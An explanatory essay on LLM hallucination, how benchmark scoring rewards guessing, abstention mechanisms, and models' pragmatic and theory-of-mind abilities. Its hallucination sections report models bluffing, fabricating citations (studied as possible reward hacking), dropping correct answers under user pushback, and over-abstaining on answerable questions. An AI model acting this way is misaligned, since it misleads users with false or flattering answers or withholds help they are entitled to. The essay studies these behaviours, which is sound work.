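Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even with a one-in-365 chance of being right. They checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

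Accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Companies use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they may select models that bluff, as students do in written exams.

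Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. The break-even point is 75%, so a model should answer only above that. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of t. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

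Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard seems worth using. Four reasoning models answered the SimpleQA questions. Each then answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares in the table are calculated from the reported scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right, no safeguard (%) | Wrong, no safeguard (%) | Right, with safeguard (%) | Wrong, with safeguard (%) |
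|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of those from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1 and no safeguard, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still abstained too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

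### Does the grading cause the bluffing?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the comparison with a student who guesses, because the student could have left the question blank, whereas a language model always computes a next token. On this view, a model never chooses between guessing and abstaining, and rewards can change only the style of what it generates.

Training can make a model more likely to produce "I don't know", which is also a sequence of tokens, even though the network doesn't pause to decide whether to speak. The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generated text in the usual way, but they abstained more when the stakes were higher. The objection is a reason not to picture a model as a nervous student, but it leaves the argument about rewards largely intact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, likewise says that hallucinations aren't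 inevitable, because models can abstain.

The emphasis on public benchmarks is harder to defend. Companies choose their own training rewards, which can have the same flaw. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on checkable answers, answering "I don't know" would have earned no more for accuracy than a wrong answer. Changing public benchmarks wouldn't by itself change such a reward.

There is also little direct proof that rewards for guessing make models guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence in invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. For example, an evaluator who counts references without looking them up rewards invented ones as much as real ones.

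The study tested 12 versions of open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about US court cases, computing-related science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate much more, but not the three models that had only been through pretraining. The effect of asking for citations differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect than asking for citations, so length alone can't explain the result.

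Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not. A simpler possible explanation for the results is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to give sources will give some even if it has stored none. Naboulsi therefore calls reward hacking possible but unproven, since proving it would require training models with different rewards. The fabrication rates may also be too high, because another language model checked the references by searching the web and failed to confirm some real ones when its searches worked badly.

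### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

Lindsey and colleagues traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined what determines whether the model answers a question. It answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise.

The researchers' graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features that favour a reply such as "I can't answer that" become active whenever a user asks it a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress this default and let the model answer. Nothing suppressed the default for the name "Michael Batkin", so the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

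The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The model then gave an answer that suited the question, since the paper was well known and in roughly the right field. A completely unknown name would have been less likely to produce a false answer, because the default would probably have stayed on.

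Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Some were active for known players, films, songs and cities, and others for unknown ones. Strengthening these features could make a model decline questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The team found the features in models that had only been pretrained, but the same features also influenced whether the chatbot versions declined to answer. Post-training seems to have made use of features that already distinguished known from unknown entities.

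Other work suggests that models often answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model wrote its first token, they compared the highest score z of any token that starts an answer with the highest score of any token that starts a phrase such as "I don't know":

Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

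A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one at a temperature of 1. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, Δ was lower for the unanswerable question 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Yet Δ still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models had useful information about whether a question was answerable, but didn't use it well enough.

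The team then searched each network for the parts that most affected Δ, typically about 5% of the total. The parts that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining acted later, and often too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining parts even a thousandfold did little to stop the networks from answering unanswerable questions.

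This looks like the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where declining was the default and recognition overrode it. The studies used different models, and Anthropic may have trained Claude to decline more readily. Nguyen and colleagues also asked different kinds of questions, either about things with no definite answer or about passages that did not contain the answer. Such questions can be full of familiar names, so a mechanism that reacts to unfamiliar ones would help little.

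### How often current models guess

For current models, the most useful figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, without web search, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

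With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. It is therefore a poor guide to how many of the model's replies are false. The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

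According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, which means it gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't get right, 22/32, or about 69%. The model was wrong on 22% of some very hard questions, but someone who sees only the 69% might think that most of what it says is false.

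Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in its row of this table follow from those two. The counts in the table are rounded.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

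Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how serious a mistake is. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, Fable's score would fall to 2 and Carbon's only to about 45.

The hallucination rate means little on its own, as an older model shows. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of only 16%. It failed to answer 84 of every 100 questions correctly, and 26% of those 84 is about 22 wrong answers. Fable 5.1 now gives about as many wrong answers, on a somewhat different set of questions, although its rate is more than twice as high.

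Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best index score was 4.8, and GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Models have improved a great deal since then, probably by more than the scores suggest, because the new version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy. Contamination doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the average index across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the questions Artificial Analysis has published and those it hasn't.

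The test doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, because the company chose questions that are difficult for current models, and many chatbots can search the web. However, access to sources doesn't solve the problem by itself. Naboulsi cites a finding that commercial legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases even though they could search a database.

### Rewards for a confident tone, and for admitting ignorance

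Human ratings can teach a model to sound confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined human ratings used in post-training and found a bias against texts that express uncertainty. In their experiments, users relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording signalled certainty.

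Naboulsi built a reward model that scored only the surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. No company is known to use such a crude reward model, but a hurried human rater who never looks up a reference works in much the same way. Raters can also reward agreement, which may be one reason some models drop a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?"

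Developers can counter this by rewarding models for abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes methods that train a model to abstain, using example abstentions or rewards that account for abstention, from methods that leave the model unchanged and decide whether to use its answer after it has replied. Training can also have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which training a model on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them, probably because such examples teach a model to state things it had not already stored.

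The AA-Omniscience results show that leading models can abstain much more than they used to. The lowest hallucination rate was 26% at the benchmark's launch, and by October 2026 it had fallen to 4%, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google hasn't explained how much of this came from training for abstention. Argon's index was not among the top three, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and it may have abstained on some questions it could have answered.

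A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but a useful model has to abstain on the right ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small additional network to decide when to abstain, using the activity of the parts they had identified. It chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own Δ, and needless abstentions fell by a factor of 2.5. The models they studied therefore already contained information that could have made their replies both more honest and more helpful.

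People have more choices than answering or declining. Someone who half remembers Kalai's birthday can say it's sometime in autumn, which is true and useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring leaves out such hedged answers, and the AA-Omniscience index gives a partly correct answer no more credit than declining to answer.

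## Can models work out what a speaker means, as people do?

A person who says that a birthday is "sometime in autumn" also conveys that she doesn't know the exact date, although none of her words mean that. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out such extra meaning. Part of the lectures appeared as *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975).

### What people convey without saying it

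In one of Grice's examples, a driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the answer means only that there is a garage nearby, which would be true even if it had closed for the day. But the driver takes the passer-by to mean that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, so he sets off. Grice called this an implicature, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words.

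Grice starts from the idea that conversation is a joint activity. Under what he called the cooperative principle, each partner contributes what the conversation needs at that point, given its purpose. He spelled this out in maxims, under which speakers should give enough information but not too much, avoid saying what they think is false or have no evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear.

The driver can then reason that the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed. The passer-by shows no sign of being unhelpful, so he must think it may be open. He also knows that the driver can work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it, so he presumably wants the driver to believe it. People seldom go through these steps consciously, but Grice counted an inference as a conversational implicature only if a listener could in principle justify it this way.

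Speakers can also convey something by conspicuously ignoring a maxim. Grice describes a reference for a philosophy job that says only that the candidate has excellent English and came to tutorials regularly. The teacher obviously knows more and knows the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. In the autumn birthday example, the speaker gives too little information because she doesn't know any more. Grice gives a similar example, in which someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town, because a more exact answer would have gone beyond his evidence.

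The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems for theories like Grice's. They predict implicatures that nobody draws, their principles can conflict, they often don't settle what the speaker meant, and speakers often have goals other than being helpful. Grice accepted that what a speaker implies is sometimes unclear. In his example, someone says that a friend who works in a bank "hasn't been to prison yet", which may mean that the friend is easily tempted or that the friend's colleagues are crooks. Experimenters also complained that Grice's maxims predict the direction of an inference but not its strength.

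### A listener who considers the speaker's choice

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) proposed a way to calculate the strength of a listener's inference about what a speaker means. The theory later became known as the rational speech act model. A later review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016), gives the easiest example. There are three faces, one with glasses, one with glasses and a hat, and one with neither. A speaker says "My friend has glasses", and the listener knows that the only other thing she could have said is "My friend has a hat".

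A literal listener rules out the plain face and has no reason to prefer either of the other two, so he gives the face with only glasses a probability of 1/2. Most people prefer that face, because a speaker whose friend had a hat would probably have mentioned the hat.

To calculate this, the theory needs a rule for the speaker. In the 2012 version, she chooses among the words that fit the face, and favours words that fit few other faces:

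P(word | face) = (1 / n_word) / Σ (1 / n_word′)

Here n_word is the number of faces the word fits, and the sum runs over all the words that fit this face. "Glasses" fits two faces, so its weight is 1/2, and "hat" fits one, so its weight is 1. For the face with both, the speaker says "glasses" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and "hat" with probability 2/3. For the face with only glasses, she always says "glasses".

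The listener then works backwards with the same rule that gives the best guess at a badly decoded message:

P(face | word) ∝ P(word | face) × P(face)

If the two faces were equally likely initially, the one with only glasses has a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The last factor, P(face), represents what the partners already share. If they have just been talking about the man with the hat, the listener might start out thinking him three times as likely as the other. Each face then has a probability of 1/2, so the listener can no longer infer which one the speaker means.

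Frank and Goodman tested the theory with sets of coloured shapes. One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another group of 263 heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. A further group heard that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets supplied P(object). The theory's predictions correlated with the listeners' average bets at 0.99. Some of those predictions were easy, such as that people who hear "blue" won't bet on a red square, but the correlation was still 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100.

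These are averages over many people, so they don't show that any one person does the calculation. People's reasoning about each other also seems to stop early. In several experiments, participants performed at chance when a game could only be solved by a further round of "she thinks that I think", though Goodman and Frank mention later work in which about 15% of participants showed signs of going deeper. Most five-year-olds accept "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them did, which an adult would find misleading. Yet three-year-olds show signs of making the right inference in games like the one with the faces. Children may be able to reason about a speaker's choice when they can see the alternatives, but may not think of "all" when they hear "some".

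### Keeping track of what someone else believes

If the driver knows that the garage shut down last week, he still understands what the passer-by meant, but he doesn't go there. To understand him, the driver has to keep the passer-by's belief separate from his own, which psychologists consider part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others.

The classic test is a story about a boy called Maxi, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to a green one. The child being tested has to say where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Children start to get this right at about four. Younger ones tend to name the green cupboard, where the chocolate is.

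Adults easily pass tests of reasoning about other minds, but they don't always use that ability in conversation. In experiments that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published from 2000 onwards, a participant and a partner sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Backs on a few compartments blocked the partner's view. The partner asked for "the small candle". The participant could see three candles, but the smallest was in a blocked compartment, so the partner had to mean the medium-sized one. Participants often looked at the smallest candle first, and some reached for it. Goodman and Frank also acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and make mistakes. A fair comparison therefore has to measure models against how people perform, which is a lower standard than perfect reasoning about other minds.

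### Models and implied meaning

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on sentences with "if". In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and it leaves open whether q is true when p is false. In conversation, people infer much more from it, and what they infer depends on the sentence.

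| What Mary says | What the scene adds | Strict logic | Expected human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50 | The lawn is still unmown | Can't tell | Paul didn't get €50 |
| If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven | John isn't hungry | Can't tell | There is pizza in the oven |

Grice's principle explains the difference. If Mary were going to pay Paul anyway, she would have no reason to mention the lawn. But whether there is pizza doesn't depend on whether John is hungry, so she must be mentioning his hunger because that is when the pizza would interest him.

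People added these inferences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, the four languages tested. Some models followed the logic perfectly and ignored the pragmatic inferences, while others applied a single reading to every sentence. Training for reasoning didn't predict which models did better, nor did architecture or whether the weights were public. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning accurately but miss what people add to it.

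That conclusion covers a very mixed group of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also Falcon 7B and a small question-answering system from before the chatbot era. All the leading models in the group have since had successors. The question's familiar format could also have worked against the models. "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" looks a lot like a logic exercise, where "can't tell" is the right answer. A model may have imitated answers to logic exercises even though it could infer what Mary meant. The people evidently took the question as ordinary talk, though the researchers left out volunteers who described themselves as neurodivergent, which probably made the human answers more uniform.

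Models interpret implied meaning more like people do when the test resembles something a user would type. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and a group of people interpreted prompts with an implied meaning. GPT-4o's interpretations were close to the human ones for all three types of prompt, and GPT-4's were particularly close for two of them. The smaller models did worse. The paper cautions against taking this as fully human-like competence, because it used prompts written for the study. Chatbots are also post-trained on a great many requests, so one would expect them to be good at understanding hints that amount to requests.

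Much of this ability seems to come from post-training. A 2023 study of implicature led by Laura Ruis, cited in *On the Same Wavelength* (2025), states in its subtitle that the method of fine-tuning matters. *Understand the Implication* (2025) trained models on written-out reasoning about what a speaker implies, which improved their recovery of implicatures by 11.12% compared with training on the right answers alone. The researchers also report benefits for related skills, such as working out what a sentence takes for granted, which memorised question-and-answer pairs would hardly help with.

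Irony is harder to judge. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several models on the Strange Stories, a psychological test from 1994 that asks why a character said something untrue. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cupboard, and a pack of flour falls out and explodes everywhere. His father comes in and exclaims how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini both considered sarcasm in their reasoning, but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet. GPT-5 explained this and all the other stories correctly. The test is over thirty years old, so the models had probably trained on discussions of it. But Claude and Grok 3 mini wouldn't have made this mistake if they had simply learned that an odd remark in a Strange Story means sarcasm.

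### Maxi's story with the details changed

Memorisation is a bigger worry with false-belief stories, because psychologists have published so many with the same plot. In the usual version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, GPT-3.5 often passed the original version but still attributed the false belief to the character in the altered one.

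Ullman's stories have been public since then, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They changed the stories in seven ways, with two questions for each. In some stories, a character had filled the misleading box himself, or a friend he trusted had told him what was inside. In two of the seven, the character could see the object because its container was transparent or it lay on top of something instead of inside it. The table gives the share of points each model earned, calculated from the published scores. A partly right answer, or one the model corrected when asked to explain it, earned half the points.

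| Model | What one character thinks another believes, usual story (%) | Five of the changes (%) | Object in plain sight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 100 | 85 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 67 | 90 | 0 |

Most of the changes no longer confuse these models much, and Claude did better when it wrote out its reasoning. In one example, a boy puts toys in a shoe box and then labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without writing out its reasoning, Claude first answered that the boy would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why.

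De Haan and colleagues suspect that the two hard changes require a reader to picture the scene, which comes naturally to people. Claude's own reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar plot and gave the answer that goes with it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the paper reports no human answers to these stories, and only four questions involve objects in plain sight, so one unclear sentence could affect half of a score. Someone coming home to fetch a flower might well glance where he left it before noticing it elsewhere.

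The plot's influence is clearer in results that de Haan and colleagues took from an earlier study. That study used a reworded set of stories in which an object is moved, and the set includes both true and false beliefs.

| Model | Stories with a false belief (%) | Stories with a true belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
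| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

A program that assumed in every story that the character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs (left) and 0% on true beliefs (right). OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini came close to that. o3-mini came closer the longer it reasoned, though the full version of o1 did better on true beliefs at higher effort. Someone who tested these models only with Maxi's story would have concluded that they understood beliefs almost perfectly. All of these models are old now, so the figures are more useful for designing tests than for judging the best models of 2026.

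Early results on theory of mind in models may partly reflect how familiar the tests were. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. New wording prevents a model from reciting a stored answer, but the tasks still followed a familiar plot. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and people a set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other non-literal language, but most of the tests came from earlier publications.

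Some evidence suggests that models represent what characters believe as well as what happens in a story. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments from 2024 on two models with 7 billion weights, in which researchers could separately read what the main character believed and what was actually true from the network's activity. When they pushed the activity along the directions that corresponded to the belief and the facts, the models' answers changed, even on tasks the researchers hadn't used to find those directions. So these small models did represent the two separately. That doesn't quite rule out a shortcut, because a model that only tracked where the character last put an object and where the object is now would also have two separate records.

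### Knowing a belief and using it

The Maxi question, "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?", is directly about a belief. Hardly anyone asks such questions in conversation, so a listener has to notice when someone's belief matters and act on it.

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests separately whether a model can infer what a character knows and whether it can apply that inference. If a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, the model might be asked whether she knows about the milk, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying was reasonable. The last two questions don't mention her beliefs, but the model needs to take them into account to answer. The study reports a gap between the two abilities. A model may correctly answer that the shopper can't know the milk is sour, then fail to predict that she will pay.

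People show this gap too. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points to people with certain clinical conditions who can identify what others believe but don't use that knowledge to predict what those others will do. Keysar's participants had a milder form of this problem when they reached for a candle their partner couldn't see. So the gap doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, but it does mean that a high score on direct questions is a poor guide to how well a model will interact with people.

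FANToM, another test in de Haan and colleagues' comparison, is closer to a real conversation. Several characters talk, and some of them don't have all the information. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it correctly answers every question about who knows what. o1-preview succeeded in 44.4% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 37.9%, GPT-4o in 11.1% and Llama 3.3 in none. GPT-4o had scored 98% on BigToM, which uses short stories about a single character. Reasoning models did much better on FANToM than most others, probably because they can go through the conversation and list what each person heard. But the model still only reads a transcript of other people talking and doesn't take part in the conversation.

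### When the belief is the user's own

The clearest comparison between onlookers and participants comes from a study of belief and fact that began as *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024). The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. James Zou, who led the work with Mirac Suzgun, describes a typical failure in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, but ChatGPT instead replies that this is a myth.

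Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the average results. Models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", a false belief reduced their accuracy by only 1.6%. In older models, the two figures were 38.6% and 15.5%, so most of the improvement was in handling other people's false beliefs rather than the user's.

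This can't be because models lack the concept of false belief, since a model that can say what Mary wrongly believes must have some way of handling false beliefs. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models were answering whether a statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. They gave ten models with public weights 1,000 statements, half of them false. Each prompt stated that the user believed the statement and asked whether the user believed it, with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as options. The right answer was always "yes". They then repeated this with 17 other expressions in place of "believe".

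With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, and with "vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher for false claims, as one would expect if the model checks the facts and agrees with the user that a false claim should be doubted. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the chains mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

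To find out whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction (%) | Must check (%) | May check (%) | Must not check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
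| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

A single sentence removed much of the problem, so the models could mostly do the task but had misjudged what the user wanted. Intervening inside the network to reduce attention to the claim while the models answered worked less well. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, but the other nine models improved little or not at all.

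One weakness of this test is that hardly anyone asks such a question. People know what they have just said they believe, so a cooperative listener would look for another purpose behind the question, most obviously "Am I right?" A model that checks the claim may therefore be drawing a reasonable implicature where the test requires a literal answer, whereas Morosi and colleagues faulted models for being too literal about lawns and pizza. Familiar text probably also leads models to check the claim, since most articles that mention the 10% myth do so to debunk it.

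The multiple-choice format doesn't fully excuse the models' mistake, because "no" is still a false answer to the question of whether the user believes something. It would also be the wrong reply in some conversations. A doctor who asks an assistant to record what a patient believes about a drug needs the patient's mistaken belief in the notes, and a tutor has to find out what a student thinks before correcting it. In both cases, a person could usually tell from the situation which kind of answer the other wanted. Nguyen and Salim had to tell the models which kind to give, and they tested only a single exchange, so it is unclear whether such an instruction would keep working through a long conversation.

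## Do models build shared understanding with the person they talk to?

In a long conversation, partners don't have to get every meaning right the first time, because they can check with each other and reuse what they have already settled. Psychologists study this with matching games. One player, the director, describes a set of figures in a certain order. The other, the matcher, has to arrange the same figures in that order without seeing the director's. The figures are often tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes made of simple shapes and have no established names. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes two partners who needed 54 words and six turns for one figure. By the third round they needed 11 words and two turns, and by the sixth only four words.

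### How two people settle on a name

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues attributed this saving to joint work. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to play the same piece and keep time with each other. Partners can only do this if they have a lot of common ground, meaning things they both know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan argue that partners also have to update this common ground from moment to moment.

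A speaker can't directly observe whether her listener has understood, so she looks for evidence. "Got it" and a sensible next remark are both evidence that he has, while a question may show that he hasn't. Clark called this exchange of evidence grounding. How much evidence partners need depends on what they are doing. An air traffic controller has to be certain that a pilot has understood, and so needs more evidence than strangers chatting in a checkout queue.

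*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how the director and matcher agree on a description. The director offers one, such as "the one like a skater". If the matcher lets her go on to the next figure, he has accepted it. Otherwise the two of them correct, extend or replace it until both accept it. They try to minimise their joint effort, and it is often less work overall for the director to offer a rough description and let the matcher ask a question than to start with a perfect one.

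Brennan and Clark later called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. In experiments they published in 1996, people who had called a shoe "the pennyloafer" to distinguish it from other shoes often kept that name when it was the only shoe left and "the shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe".

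Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a simpler explanation in 2004. Hearing a word makes it easier to produce, which psychologists call priming. Two partners could therefore drift towards the same words automatically, without keeping track of what the other knows. Both theories predict that partners will come to use the same words, so repetition alone doesn't show which is right. Speakers' return to "the shoe" with a new partner supports Clark's theory, because the word "pennyloafer" is just as recent whoever the partner is. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, since a new partner may also remind the speaker less of the old name.

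### How people fix misunderstandings

When grounding fails, people use repair, which means pointing out and fixing problems in hearing, speaking or understanding. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from eight language families. In all of them, listeners had ways to signal a problem so that the speaker could fix it, and they did this about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

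The signals range from vague to specific. A listener who has missed everything can say "Huh?", one who has missed a name can ask "Who?", and one who has a guess can ask "You mean Anna?" A more specific question takes the listener slightly more effort but usually saves the speaker a lot, which fits Clark's idea that partners minimise their joint effort.

People aren't always this cooperative in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often started a repair but left it unfinished. Someone typing to a chatbot may also put up with a misunderstanding that they would fix face to face.

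### Twelve baskets in four rounds

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which can process pictures, build common ground in a matching game (*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*). One player, the director, saw 12 pictures of baskets and described them one at a time in a text chat. The other, the matcher, had the same baskets mixed with a few others and could ask as many questions as needed. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds in the same roles, with the same 12 baskets in a new order each time.

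| Director | Matcher | Number of pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | About 85% | Fell by about 15 points per round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No significant change |

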